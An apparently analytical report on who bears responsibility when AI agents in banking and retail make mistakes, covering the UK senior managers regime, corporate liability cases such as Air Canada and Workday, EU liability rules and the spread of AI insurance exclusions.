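Two regulators run the SMCR. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. An executive normally needs a regulator's approval before taking a senior role such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The bank also files a written statement of what that person is responsible for.

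If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, senior managers must also follow a conduct code that requires them to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. The regulator can fine the manager, publicly censure them or ban them from the industry. It has to prove that the manager fell short, not just that the bank broke a rule. The bank isn't allowed to pay the manager's fine or buy insurance against it.

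Directors' duties, by contrast, apply to every member of the board, so after a bad collective decision it can be hard to say which directors should have done more. In Delaware, shareholders bringing an oversight claim also have to prove bad faith. Under the SMCR, the regulator starts with a named executive and a written description of their job, and carelessness can be enough to hold that person accountable.

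No senior role is specific to AI, and both regulators told Parliament that none is needed. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and on the chief risk officer. But the executive in charge of disputed payments would still be responsible for how the agent treats customers, and probably couldn't avoid that responsibility by blaming the other two. That seems right. When US banks appointed a chief risk officer, desk managers may have watched their own risks less closely, and appointing a "head of AI" could have the same effect.

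### What the regulators have said about agents

In 2024 the FCA and PRA took the view that the SMCR already covered AI, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were doing too little about AI's risks. It asked the FCA to provide practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm.

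The FCA had told the committee that individuals at financial firms were "on the hook" for such harm. That left unclear how those individuals could avoid being at fault. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers wanted the regulator to clarify this.

In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board had commissioned, found the regime sound but identified where it could come under strain. The review describes autonomy by the person's role, using the same five names as Feng and colleagues. The SMCR works well while people operate the AI, collaborate with it or take its recommendations. The difficulty begins when they only approve actions the AI has prepared, or observe the results, because the model may then be too opaque, or change too much over time, for anyone to identify who was responsible. The bank's agent settles claims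 by itself up to a limit, so its manager is an observer, the role in which responsibility under the regime is least certain.

No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted to change the accountability model, though many asked how to comply with it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay as it is, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, talks with industry and the regulator's own testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by Latham & Watkins, says the FCA guidance covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision to follow. The insurance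 press paid most attention to "overreliance" on AI providers, which O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports as a risk the FCA identified. A manager whose only evidence about an agent comes from its vendor seems to be a clear case of overreliance.

On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) says regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) says this applies even if an outside company supplies the technology, and that firms have to consider the resilience of their partners' services as well as their own. Firms also need to establish how customers authorise an agent's transactions and whether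 customers understand how much authority they have given the agent. Separate FCA guidance for consumers describes two controls: approving each transaction or letting the agent act within set limits.

David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thinks the October findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). An FCA manager had said in June that the publication needed to "answer the most urgent questions" (FOW, 2026). The most urgent question for a senior manager is probably how much testing is enough, and repeating that managers are accountable doesn't answer it.

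The FCA has a reasonable defence. A fixed number of tests would be too many for a small broker and too few for a large bank, and it would soon be out of date. The industry is also divided on what it wants. In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a response from the financial industry group TheCityUK, some members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

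A 2026 bill would lighten parts of the regime. In July 2025 the Treasury had consulted on removing from legislation the certification rules, which require firms to vet less senior staff every year, and on requiring advance approval for fewer senior roles. Those proposals would keep the duty to take reasonable steps, which is the part of the regime that matters for AI agents.

### A model that changes every week

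In January 2026, Mills asked in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services* what reasonable steps look like when a model updates weekly and contains components the firm doesn't control. Suppose the bank's vendor supplies such a model, and the responsible manager can't inspect it. Many managers are in a similar position. The FCA talked to about 140 firms in 2025 and called it a "challenge" for them to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

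Not understanding the model is unlikely to be a defence. In *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), WilmerHale interprets the FCA's position to be that a lack of explainability does not excuse a breach.

The closest precedent is a 2018 computer failure at the bank TSB, which didn't involve AI. TSB moved its customers to a new system that failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly. He hadn't obtained enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. The PRA faulted his oversight of the supplier, a task a manager can do without being able to read the supplier's code.

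By analogy, the bank's manager should test what each version does. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the Mills Review also points towards monitoring a model live rather than checking it once at deployment. Like the retailer, the bank could run every new version on a private set of past claims. If a version handles 3,000 of them without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on similar claims is probably below about 1 in 1,000.

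The new version could then decide 5% of live claims for two days while the old one handles the rest. That is about 167 claims, few enough for staff to check them all. If the update has made the agent wrong 5% of the time, they should find about eight errors. Without the trial, the faulty version would make about 583 wrong decisions in its first week. The trial could miss smaller faults, because at an error rate of 0.3% there is a 60% chance that all 167 decisions are right. The bank would still need its regular audits to find smaller faults.

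This only works if the vendor lets the bank delay an update by a few days. If the vendor refuses, customers will use each new version before the bank has tested it. It would then probably be reasonable to reduce the agent's authority, for example by letting it only make suggestions. CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* also raises the practical questions of whether the firm can suspend an agent without disrupting its services and whether it can switch to another model. A manager who can do both has much less need to understand the current model's internal workings.

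Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a manager approves a tool that did well in its pilot, after being advised that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Decisions that took a month now take two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome as before. The tool fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

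At the bank's volume, a 5% failure rate affects 2,500 customers a month. The manager could still defend approving the tool if the pilot gave no sign of failure on that scale, but could not defend leaving it running for six months, since an audit of 1,000 decisions would have found about 50 failures in the first month. The manager's position depends heavily on what happened after launch. However, no regulator has confirmed this reading, and a manager who follows every step described here can't be sure in advance that the FCA would consider it enough.

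### Whether personal accountability changes conduct

The UK regulators' own evidence is encouraging but weak. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the SMCR, about 95% of the firms that answered a survey said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But they were giving their regulator an opinion of its own rules, so a high figure was likely whether or not behaviour had improved. There was also no comparison group. Researchers could better estimate the regime's effect by comparing complaints or rule breaches at firms that joined in 2016 with those at similar firms that joined in 2019, though banks and brokers differ in many other ways.

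A historical study gives better evidence that personal liability causes bankers to take fewer risks. In the nineteenth century, New England states stopped a husband's creditors from taking his wife's property, but only for couples who married after the law changed. Some bankers therefore had less to lose than others for reasons unrelated to their banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The property at stake was a family fortune, a far greater threat than a fine the size of Abarca's, so the SMCR may have a smaller effect.

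Executives can adapt to clawback, which lets a company take back a bonus it has already paid. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) studied US companies that chose to adopt clawback for misstated accounts. After adoption, managers distorted profits less through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as the timing of spending, and total distortion did not fall. A bank that clawed back bonuses for wrongly paid claims might get fewer of those but more wrongful refusals, unless it counted both kinds of error.

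Performance targets can also weaken clawback. In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Harris and colleagues (2018) found that the threat of losing a bonus made people take less risk, but the effect was weaker when they had to hit a target to earn it. An executive who must reach a savings target to earn a bonus may therefore deploy a questionable AI agent despite a clawback clause.

If the SMCR does change conduct, fear for one's career is probably the main reason, since regulators have rarely fined senior managers for failing to take reasonable steps. Suppose that launching an agent too early earns a manager a £50,000 bonus and carries a 2% chance of punishment. An £80,000 fine would cost the manager £1,600 on average, far less than the bonus. A ban that took away £3 million in future earnings would cost £60,000 on average, more than the bonus. Mills makes the related point that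 a company racing to adopt AI may treat fines as a cost of growth, but it can't take over an executive's personal accountability.

### Paperwork, caution and scapegoats

Critics say the regime mostly produces documents. A 2019 FCA review gives them some support. It found that, three years after the conduct rules began, banks often couldn't explain what a breach would look like in their own business. AI may add to the paperwork. Ropes & Gray advises firms to be ready to show how their AI governance operates in practice, and managers could respond by filing every email in case they need a defence. The weekly test results are a better record, because the manager needs them anyway to decide whether to accept the update.

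The committee also appears to have heard that unclear standards and fear of personal liability may be holding back the use of AI. Firms have an interest in saying so, since it supports their case for lighter rules, but the claim is plausible. A manager who rejects a good agent faces no penalty under the SMCR, while customers keep waiting a month for a decision. However, the regime is meant to encourage some of this caution, since a manager who can't test an agent should hesitate to approve it. Clearer guidance would mainly help managers who have tested an agent properly and are still afraid to approve it.

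Scapegoating seems the most serious objection. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Many of the technology chiefs in IBM's June study described a similar position. The TSB case ended with a personal fine for one executive, although a migration on that scale involved many others. A bank can reduce the risk by naming only someone who has the power to reject an update and switch the agent off, and by writing that power into the statement of responsibilities. If the chief executive later overrules that person, the bank should record it.

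### Singapore and Australia

Both countries also expect financial firms to name responsible executives, but the consequences differ.

| | UK | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | SMCR, from 2016 | Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, from 2021 | Financial Accountability Regime, from 2024 for banks and 2025 for insurers and pension funds |
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding in themselves | Binding |
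| What a named executive must do | Take reasonable steps in a defined area | Be clearly responsible for a core function | Take reasonable steps in a defined area |
| Main consequences of failure | Fine, censure or ban | A worse supervisory assessment of the firm; other laws allow bans | Loss of deferred pay, or disqualification |

Singapore relies more on supervision than on punishment. In November 2025 its financial regulator proposed separate guidelines on AI risk, which cover agents. The regulator would expect boards and senior managers to oversee how their institutions use AI. The proposed guidelines would give executives more guidance on good practice than the accountability guidelines do, but would not make any individual liable.

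Australian firms generally have to hold back at least 40% of an accountable executive's bonus for at least four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in the duty. No study has yet shown that this leads to better decisions about AI. The delay does suit agents in one respect, because if a fault takes two years to appear, the firm can still cut the bonus of the person who approved the launch, even if that person has since changed jobs.

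## Company liability and insurance

Regulators can punish a named executive at a bank, but the company or the people harmed bear most of the cost of an AI agent's mistakes. If a company expects to pay for all the harm, it has a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. If it expects to pay for only part, it may skip some of those safeguards, and insurance can make that more or less likely.

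### How liability changes the calculation

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has a 2% chance each year of leaking customer records, and a leak would cost customers $10 million. A filter on the agent's outgoing messages costs $40,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The filter therefore reduces expected harm from $200,000 to $100,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it owed, which lawyers call due care. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and his reasoning gives these results for the filter:

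| Situation | Yearly saving from the filter to whoever decides | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all the harm | $100,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the company pays for only 30% of the harm | $30,000 | No |
| Negligence, and courts know the filter was due | $200,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, but courts would fault a missing filter only 15% of the time | $30,000 | No |
| The vendor decides, and its liability is capped at $120,000 | $1,200 | No |
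| Strict liability, and the company has only $3 million | $30,000 | No |
| Negligence with courts that know, and the company has only $3 million | $60,000 | Yes |

A company may pay for only 30% of the harm because many victims never learn what happened or don't think a claim is worth the trouble. The retailer would buy the filter only if it expected to pay for at least 40% of the harm.

A negligence rule applied by well-informed courts gives the retailer a stronger reason to buy the filter than strict liability does. The retailer owes nothing if it has the filter and faces the full $200,000 of expected harm if it doesn't. Even a retailer that paid for only 30% of the harm would save $60,000. But if courts didn't make the retailer pay for the half of the leaks that would have happened even with the filter, the filter would save it $100,000, the same as under strict liability.

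The rule works only if courts know what care was due, and they have little settled practice to guide them on AI agents. If a judge is unlikely to recognise that a filter was missing, the retailer can skip it. Uncertainty can also make companies spend too much. A retailer that expected a court to require a $150,000 filter would buy it to avoid $200,000 of liability, even if the filter's benefit was only $100,000.

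Strict liability also affects how much a company deploys. Suppose the agent earns the retailer $80,000 a year after paying for the filter, while customers still face $100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the retailer would lose $20,000 by launching the agent, so it wouldn't. Under negligence it would launch, because it has taken due care and customers would bear the remaining harm. Courts usually ask whether a company used an agent carefully, and seldom whether it should have used one at all or given it less work.

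That is an argument for strict liability where an agent stays dangerous despite every reasonable precaution. The argument is weaker where the company can't charge for all the benefits the agent provides. If faster refunds were worth $50,000 to customers, the launch would leave everyone combined $30,000 better off, but strict liability would prevent it.

The cap on the vendor's liability matters if only the vendor can install the filter. If the cap is one year's fees, or $120,000, the vendor saves 1% of that, or $1,200, by installing it. The retailer bears the other $9.88 million and would save $98,800, so it should be willing to pay the vendor $40,000 for the filter. But the retailer has to know that the filter is missing, and the vendor has little reason to mention it.

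Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company with $3 million could cause $10 million of harm, it can lose only $3 million, so it ignores the other $7 million. This is a reason to worry about small vendors and about large companies that put a risky agent in a thinly funded subsidiary.

### Whether a company can blame its AI

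Courts and legislators have mostly rejected the idea that an AI system's independence excuses the company using it. Air Canada's chatbot gave a man wrong information about fares when he was booking a flight. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had apparently argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal awarded the man $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

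The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It applied negligence without saying how much testing would have been enough, so the decision gives the retailer little help in choosing safeguards. Few people will sue over a few hundred dollars. If one wronged customer in ten sues, the retailer pays for 10% of the harm, well below the 40% at which the filter becomes worth buying.

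California has enacted a similar principle. Section 1714.46, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow. The retailer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the agent didn't cause it, or that the vendor was partly at fault. The statute doesn't create strict liability, so in an ordinary negligence case the customer still has to prove that the retailer was careless.

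### Suing the vendor

People harmed by an agent can also try to sue the company that sold it. The leading US case is against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. Every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

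US discrimination law covers employers and agents who act on their behalf. In July 2024, in a lawsuit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let others proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. Those claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

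In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended claims against Workday (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). She accepted that California law may protect applicants in other states if the conduct took place in California. She also allowed a claim that the software may penalise disabled people indirectly, for example because of gaps in their employment. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

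Workday could argue that an employer can't control software whose rules it can't inspect, so the vendor isn't the employer's agent. Chang answers that an employer keeps the right to control the vendor, even if it rarely uses that right, because it can end the contract, change the settings, audit the results and overrule a rejection. This seems persuasive for a product that ranks or rejects people, but much less so for one that only stores applications. Chang makes roughly the same distinction.

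If the theory succeeds, the liability cap in a vendor's contract will protect the vendor much less, because job applicants never signed the contract. The vendor would then have a stronger reason to test for bias before selling the product. Employers would probably still face liability. The court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of follow-on claims against employers. An employer that had the right to audit but never used it would find it hard to blame the vendor.

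### The EU's rules and their dates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless, and it applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written it into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

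Injured people will find it easier to prove their case because courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Many countries, but not Finland, will still let a manufacturer escape liability if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence makes the rule less strict for new technology, where unknown faults are most likely.

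The directive matters less for the refund agent than its publicity suggests, because it does not cover a wrongly refused refund. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* lists the harm covered as death, injury (including psychological damage), and damage to property or data used for personal purposes. Under the Council of the European Union's text, people can still claim under a contract or other national law, as a customer owed a refund normally would.

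The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, and a deployer is usually only a user. But the European Parliament notes that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A company that heavily rebuilt an agent it had bought to run warehouse robots might therefore be strictly liable if a robot hurt someone. What counts as "substantial" will matter to companies that customise agents.

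A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose losses the first directive leaves out. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but under certain conditions courts could have presumed that the fault caused the harm and ordered AI providers to produce evidence. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A customer who loses money to an agent's error therefore still depends on national rules and may struggle to learn what the deployer did or failed to do.

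The AI Act could eventually help courts decide what care a company owed. It will require companies that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A judge could treat a breach of those duties as evidence of negligence. But Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, which include the main duties of companies that use these systems.

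| Rules | Date they apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for labelling by older content generators | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 | Screening job applicants |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 | AI in a toy |

The dates come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that handles refunds probably isn't. According to Orrick, listed high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 will be exempt from the new requirements unless they are substantially modified. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and perhaps to avoid improving their systems afterwards.

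### How insurance changes the incentive

If an insurer covers the retailer's entire $10 million risk and charges the same premium with or without the filter, the retailer has no financial reason to buy the filter. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

The insurer can restore the incentive by tying the premium to the safeguard. Before adding its own costs, it would charge $200,000 a year without the filter and $100,000 with it, and the retailer would buy the filter. A 10% discount would be too small, because it would save the retailer only $20,000. The insurer could instead make the retailer bear the first $5 million of any loss. The filter would then save the retailer $50,000 a year, just enough to justify buying it.

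Insurance could even make some companies more careful. Without insurance, the company with $3 million skips the filter. If a law or a large customer required it to carry $10 million of cover, and the filter cut its premium by $100,000, the company would buy the filter. This depends on the insurer checking that the filter exists and works.

Until recently, most insurers did not factor AI into their prices. A policy written before companies used AI agents may cover the agents' mistakes because it doesn't exclude them, which insurers call silent cover. This weakens companies' incentive to make their agents careful, because an insurer that never asked about a company's agents can't charge more for careless ones. It also leaves both the insurer and the company unsure what the policy covers. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers'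 policies still don't mention AI and that claims could end in disputes.

### The exclusions of 2026

In January 2026 insurers gained standard wording for excluding AI from general liability policies, which cover companies against claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, wrote the wording. Most US insurers base their policies on ISO's forms. The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for other policies.

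| Exclusion | Policies | Claims it removes if they arise from AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Nearly any claim involving AI, including statements about it |

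The ISO forms apply to generative AI, which they define broadly. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the definition covers any machine-learning model that can create content or responses. That would include the model inside almost any current agent. The forms can also exclude claims with only a slight link to AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate.

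Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed generative AI exclusions by April. Rosanes also cites a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records for such exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them already in force. The count doesn't support the title's claim about the number of policies, because one insurer can file the same exclusion in many states and for several kinds of policy, and a filing in force only permits the insurer to use it.

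Nobody seems to know how many insurance policies contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusion forms, could not say how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects rapid adoption but thinks competition may lead some insurers to charge extra for the risk instead. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers continuing to offer it.

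The ISO forms would hardly affect coverage for the refund agent's most likely mistakes, because general liability insurance was never meant to cover a wrongly refused refund. They would matter if the agent falsely accused a customer of fraud in a message to someone else. Companies whose agents control vehicles or machinery have much more to lose from the forms.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious because one fault can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $250,000 loss from its AI agent. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20, or $5 million. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of $250 million in claims and otherwise has none. The average is $2.5 million a year in both cases, but the second risk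 could bankrupt a small insurer.

An exclusion can make a large company more careful, since a retailer that has to pay the whole $10 million itself has a strong reason to buy the filter. But the company has to know it has lost its cover, and many don't, according to Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that plans to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). An exclusion also does nothing for customers harmed by a company that can't afford to compensate them.

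### Directors' and officers' policies

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for legal defence and settlements when someone sues a company's leaders. It is one reason the threat of a derivative suit has less effect than one would expect from the sums involved. Insurers paid the 2021 Boeing settlement, for example. In Delaware a company generally can't reimburse its directors for a derivative settlement, so directors depend heavily on the policy.

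Berkley's exclusion would remove much of that protection where AI is involved. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes the exclusion as intended for D&O policies, among others. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to insurers at Lloyd's of London, reproduces an absolute exclusion with the same key terms. It applies to AI used "by any person or entity", inadequate AI policies or training, promises made by a chatbot, and the company's statements about its AI plans or about threats from AI.

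Under that wording, a policy would probably not cover a shareholder suit against the retailer's directors for ignoring warnings about the refund agent. It would also not cover a suit over AI washing or, arguably, claims like those against DoubleVerify's directors over harm from other companies' AI.

The wording of such an exclusion can decide how far it reaches. PLUS (2026), an association for professional liability insurers, contrasts a policy that excludes claims "for" bodily injury with one that excludes claims "based upon or arising out of" it. The same distinction should apply to AI. A shareholder suit over the refund agent is a claim for breach of duty, so directors might still be covered if the policy excluded only claims "for" AI errors, but probably not if it excluded claims "arising out of" AI.

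Defining AI is also difficult. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether an exclusion covers chatbots or software that completes documents, and whether the policyholder can tell which of its systems fit the definition. A retailer cannot identify all of those systems if its list of AI agents is incomplete.

It is unclear whether these exclusions would improve directors' decisions. A director with no cover has a stronger reason to respond to warnings about an agent. But under these exclusions, a board that tests its agents gets no better terms than one that doesn't. Some directors might also ask for fewer reports on AI or refuse to serve. A policy that covered directors only if the company audited its agents would reward careful boards.

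### What cyber insurance suggests

Supporters of AI insurance hope that insurers will act as private regulators by requiring safeguards and charging careless companies more. People had similar hopes for cyber insurance more than 20 years ago.

In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues found that many US insurers priced cyber insurance using simple rates that ignored a company's own security, while more sophisticated insurers used answers from security questionnaires. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers hoped.

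Cyber insurers suffered heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. From about 2020 they responded by raising prices and insisting on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Some companies probably installed it sooner as a result, but security advice, regulation and the attacks themselves also encouraged adoption, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. This experience suggests that insurers can spread a safeguard once they know it works, but they may need years of losses to find out which safeguards work.

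Insurers don't yet know which safeguards reduce losses from AI. Kenneally studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and asked whether standard cyber safeguards would have helped. In 329 of them (92%), none applied, and in the other 28 they would have helped only partly. She classified the incidents herself and her company would benefit from the conclusion, but it is plausible. Multi-factor authentication, for example, confirms who is logging in, but doesn't check whether an authorised agent was right to refuse a refund. Kenneally assessed safeguards designed for break-ins, not payment caps or audits of an agent's decisions, so her result doesn't show that AI incidents are unpreventable.

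Hopkins suggests questions that insurers could ask applicants, including who checks the AI's output, what training users receive and how contracts divide the liability. They are a reasonable start, but a retailer whose agent had no payment cap could still answer all of them well. None covers how often the agent is wrong, the most it could lose before someone stopped it, or how quickly staff could take over. Those answers would better help insurers distinguish a $250,000 risk from a $16.7 million one.

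Insurers that specialise in AI may learn faster. National Law Review reports that the start-up Armilla, working with Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re have introduced dedicated AI cover. Kenneally says these policies tend to be narrow and have low limits. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general policies, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance. However, Rosanes reports that no insurer offers an equivalent for AI through the state-approved market that most small businesses use.

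An insurer with hundreds of similar clients could eventually see rare failures that no single retailer would encounter in years of testing, and warn its other clients. It could also notice that too many of its clients depend on one model. Until then, a retailer can ask its broker to state in writing which of its policies would pay if its AI agent leaked records, paid thousands of false claims or led to a suit against the directors. Executives should have the broker's answer before they approve the agent, because they need to count uninsured losses when they decide how much the agent may lose.
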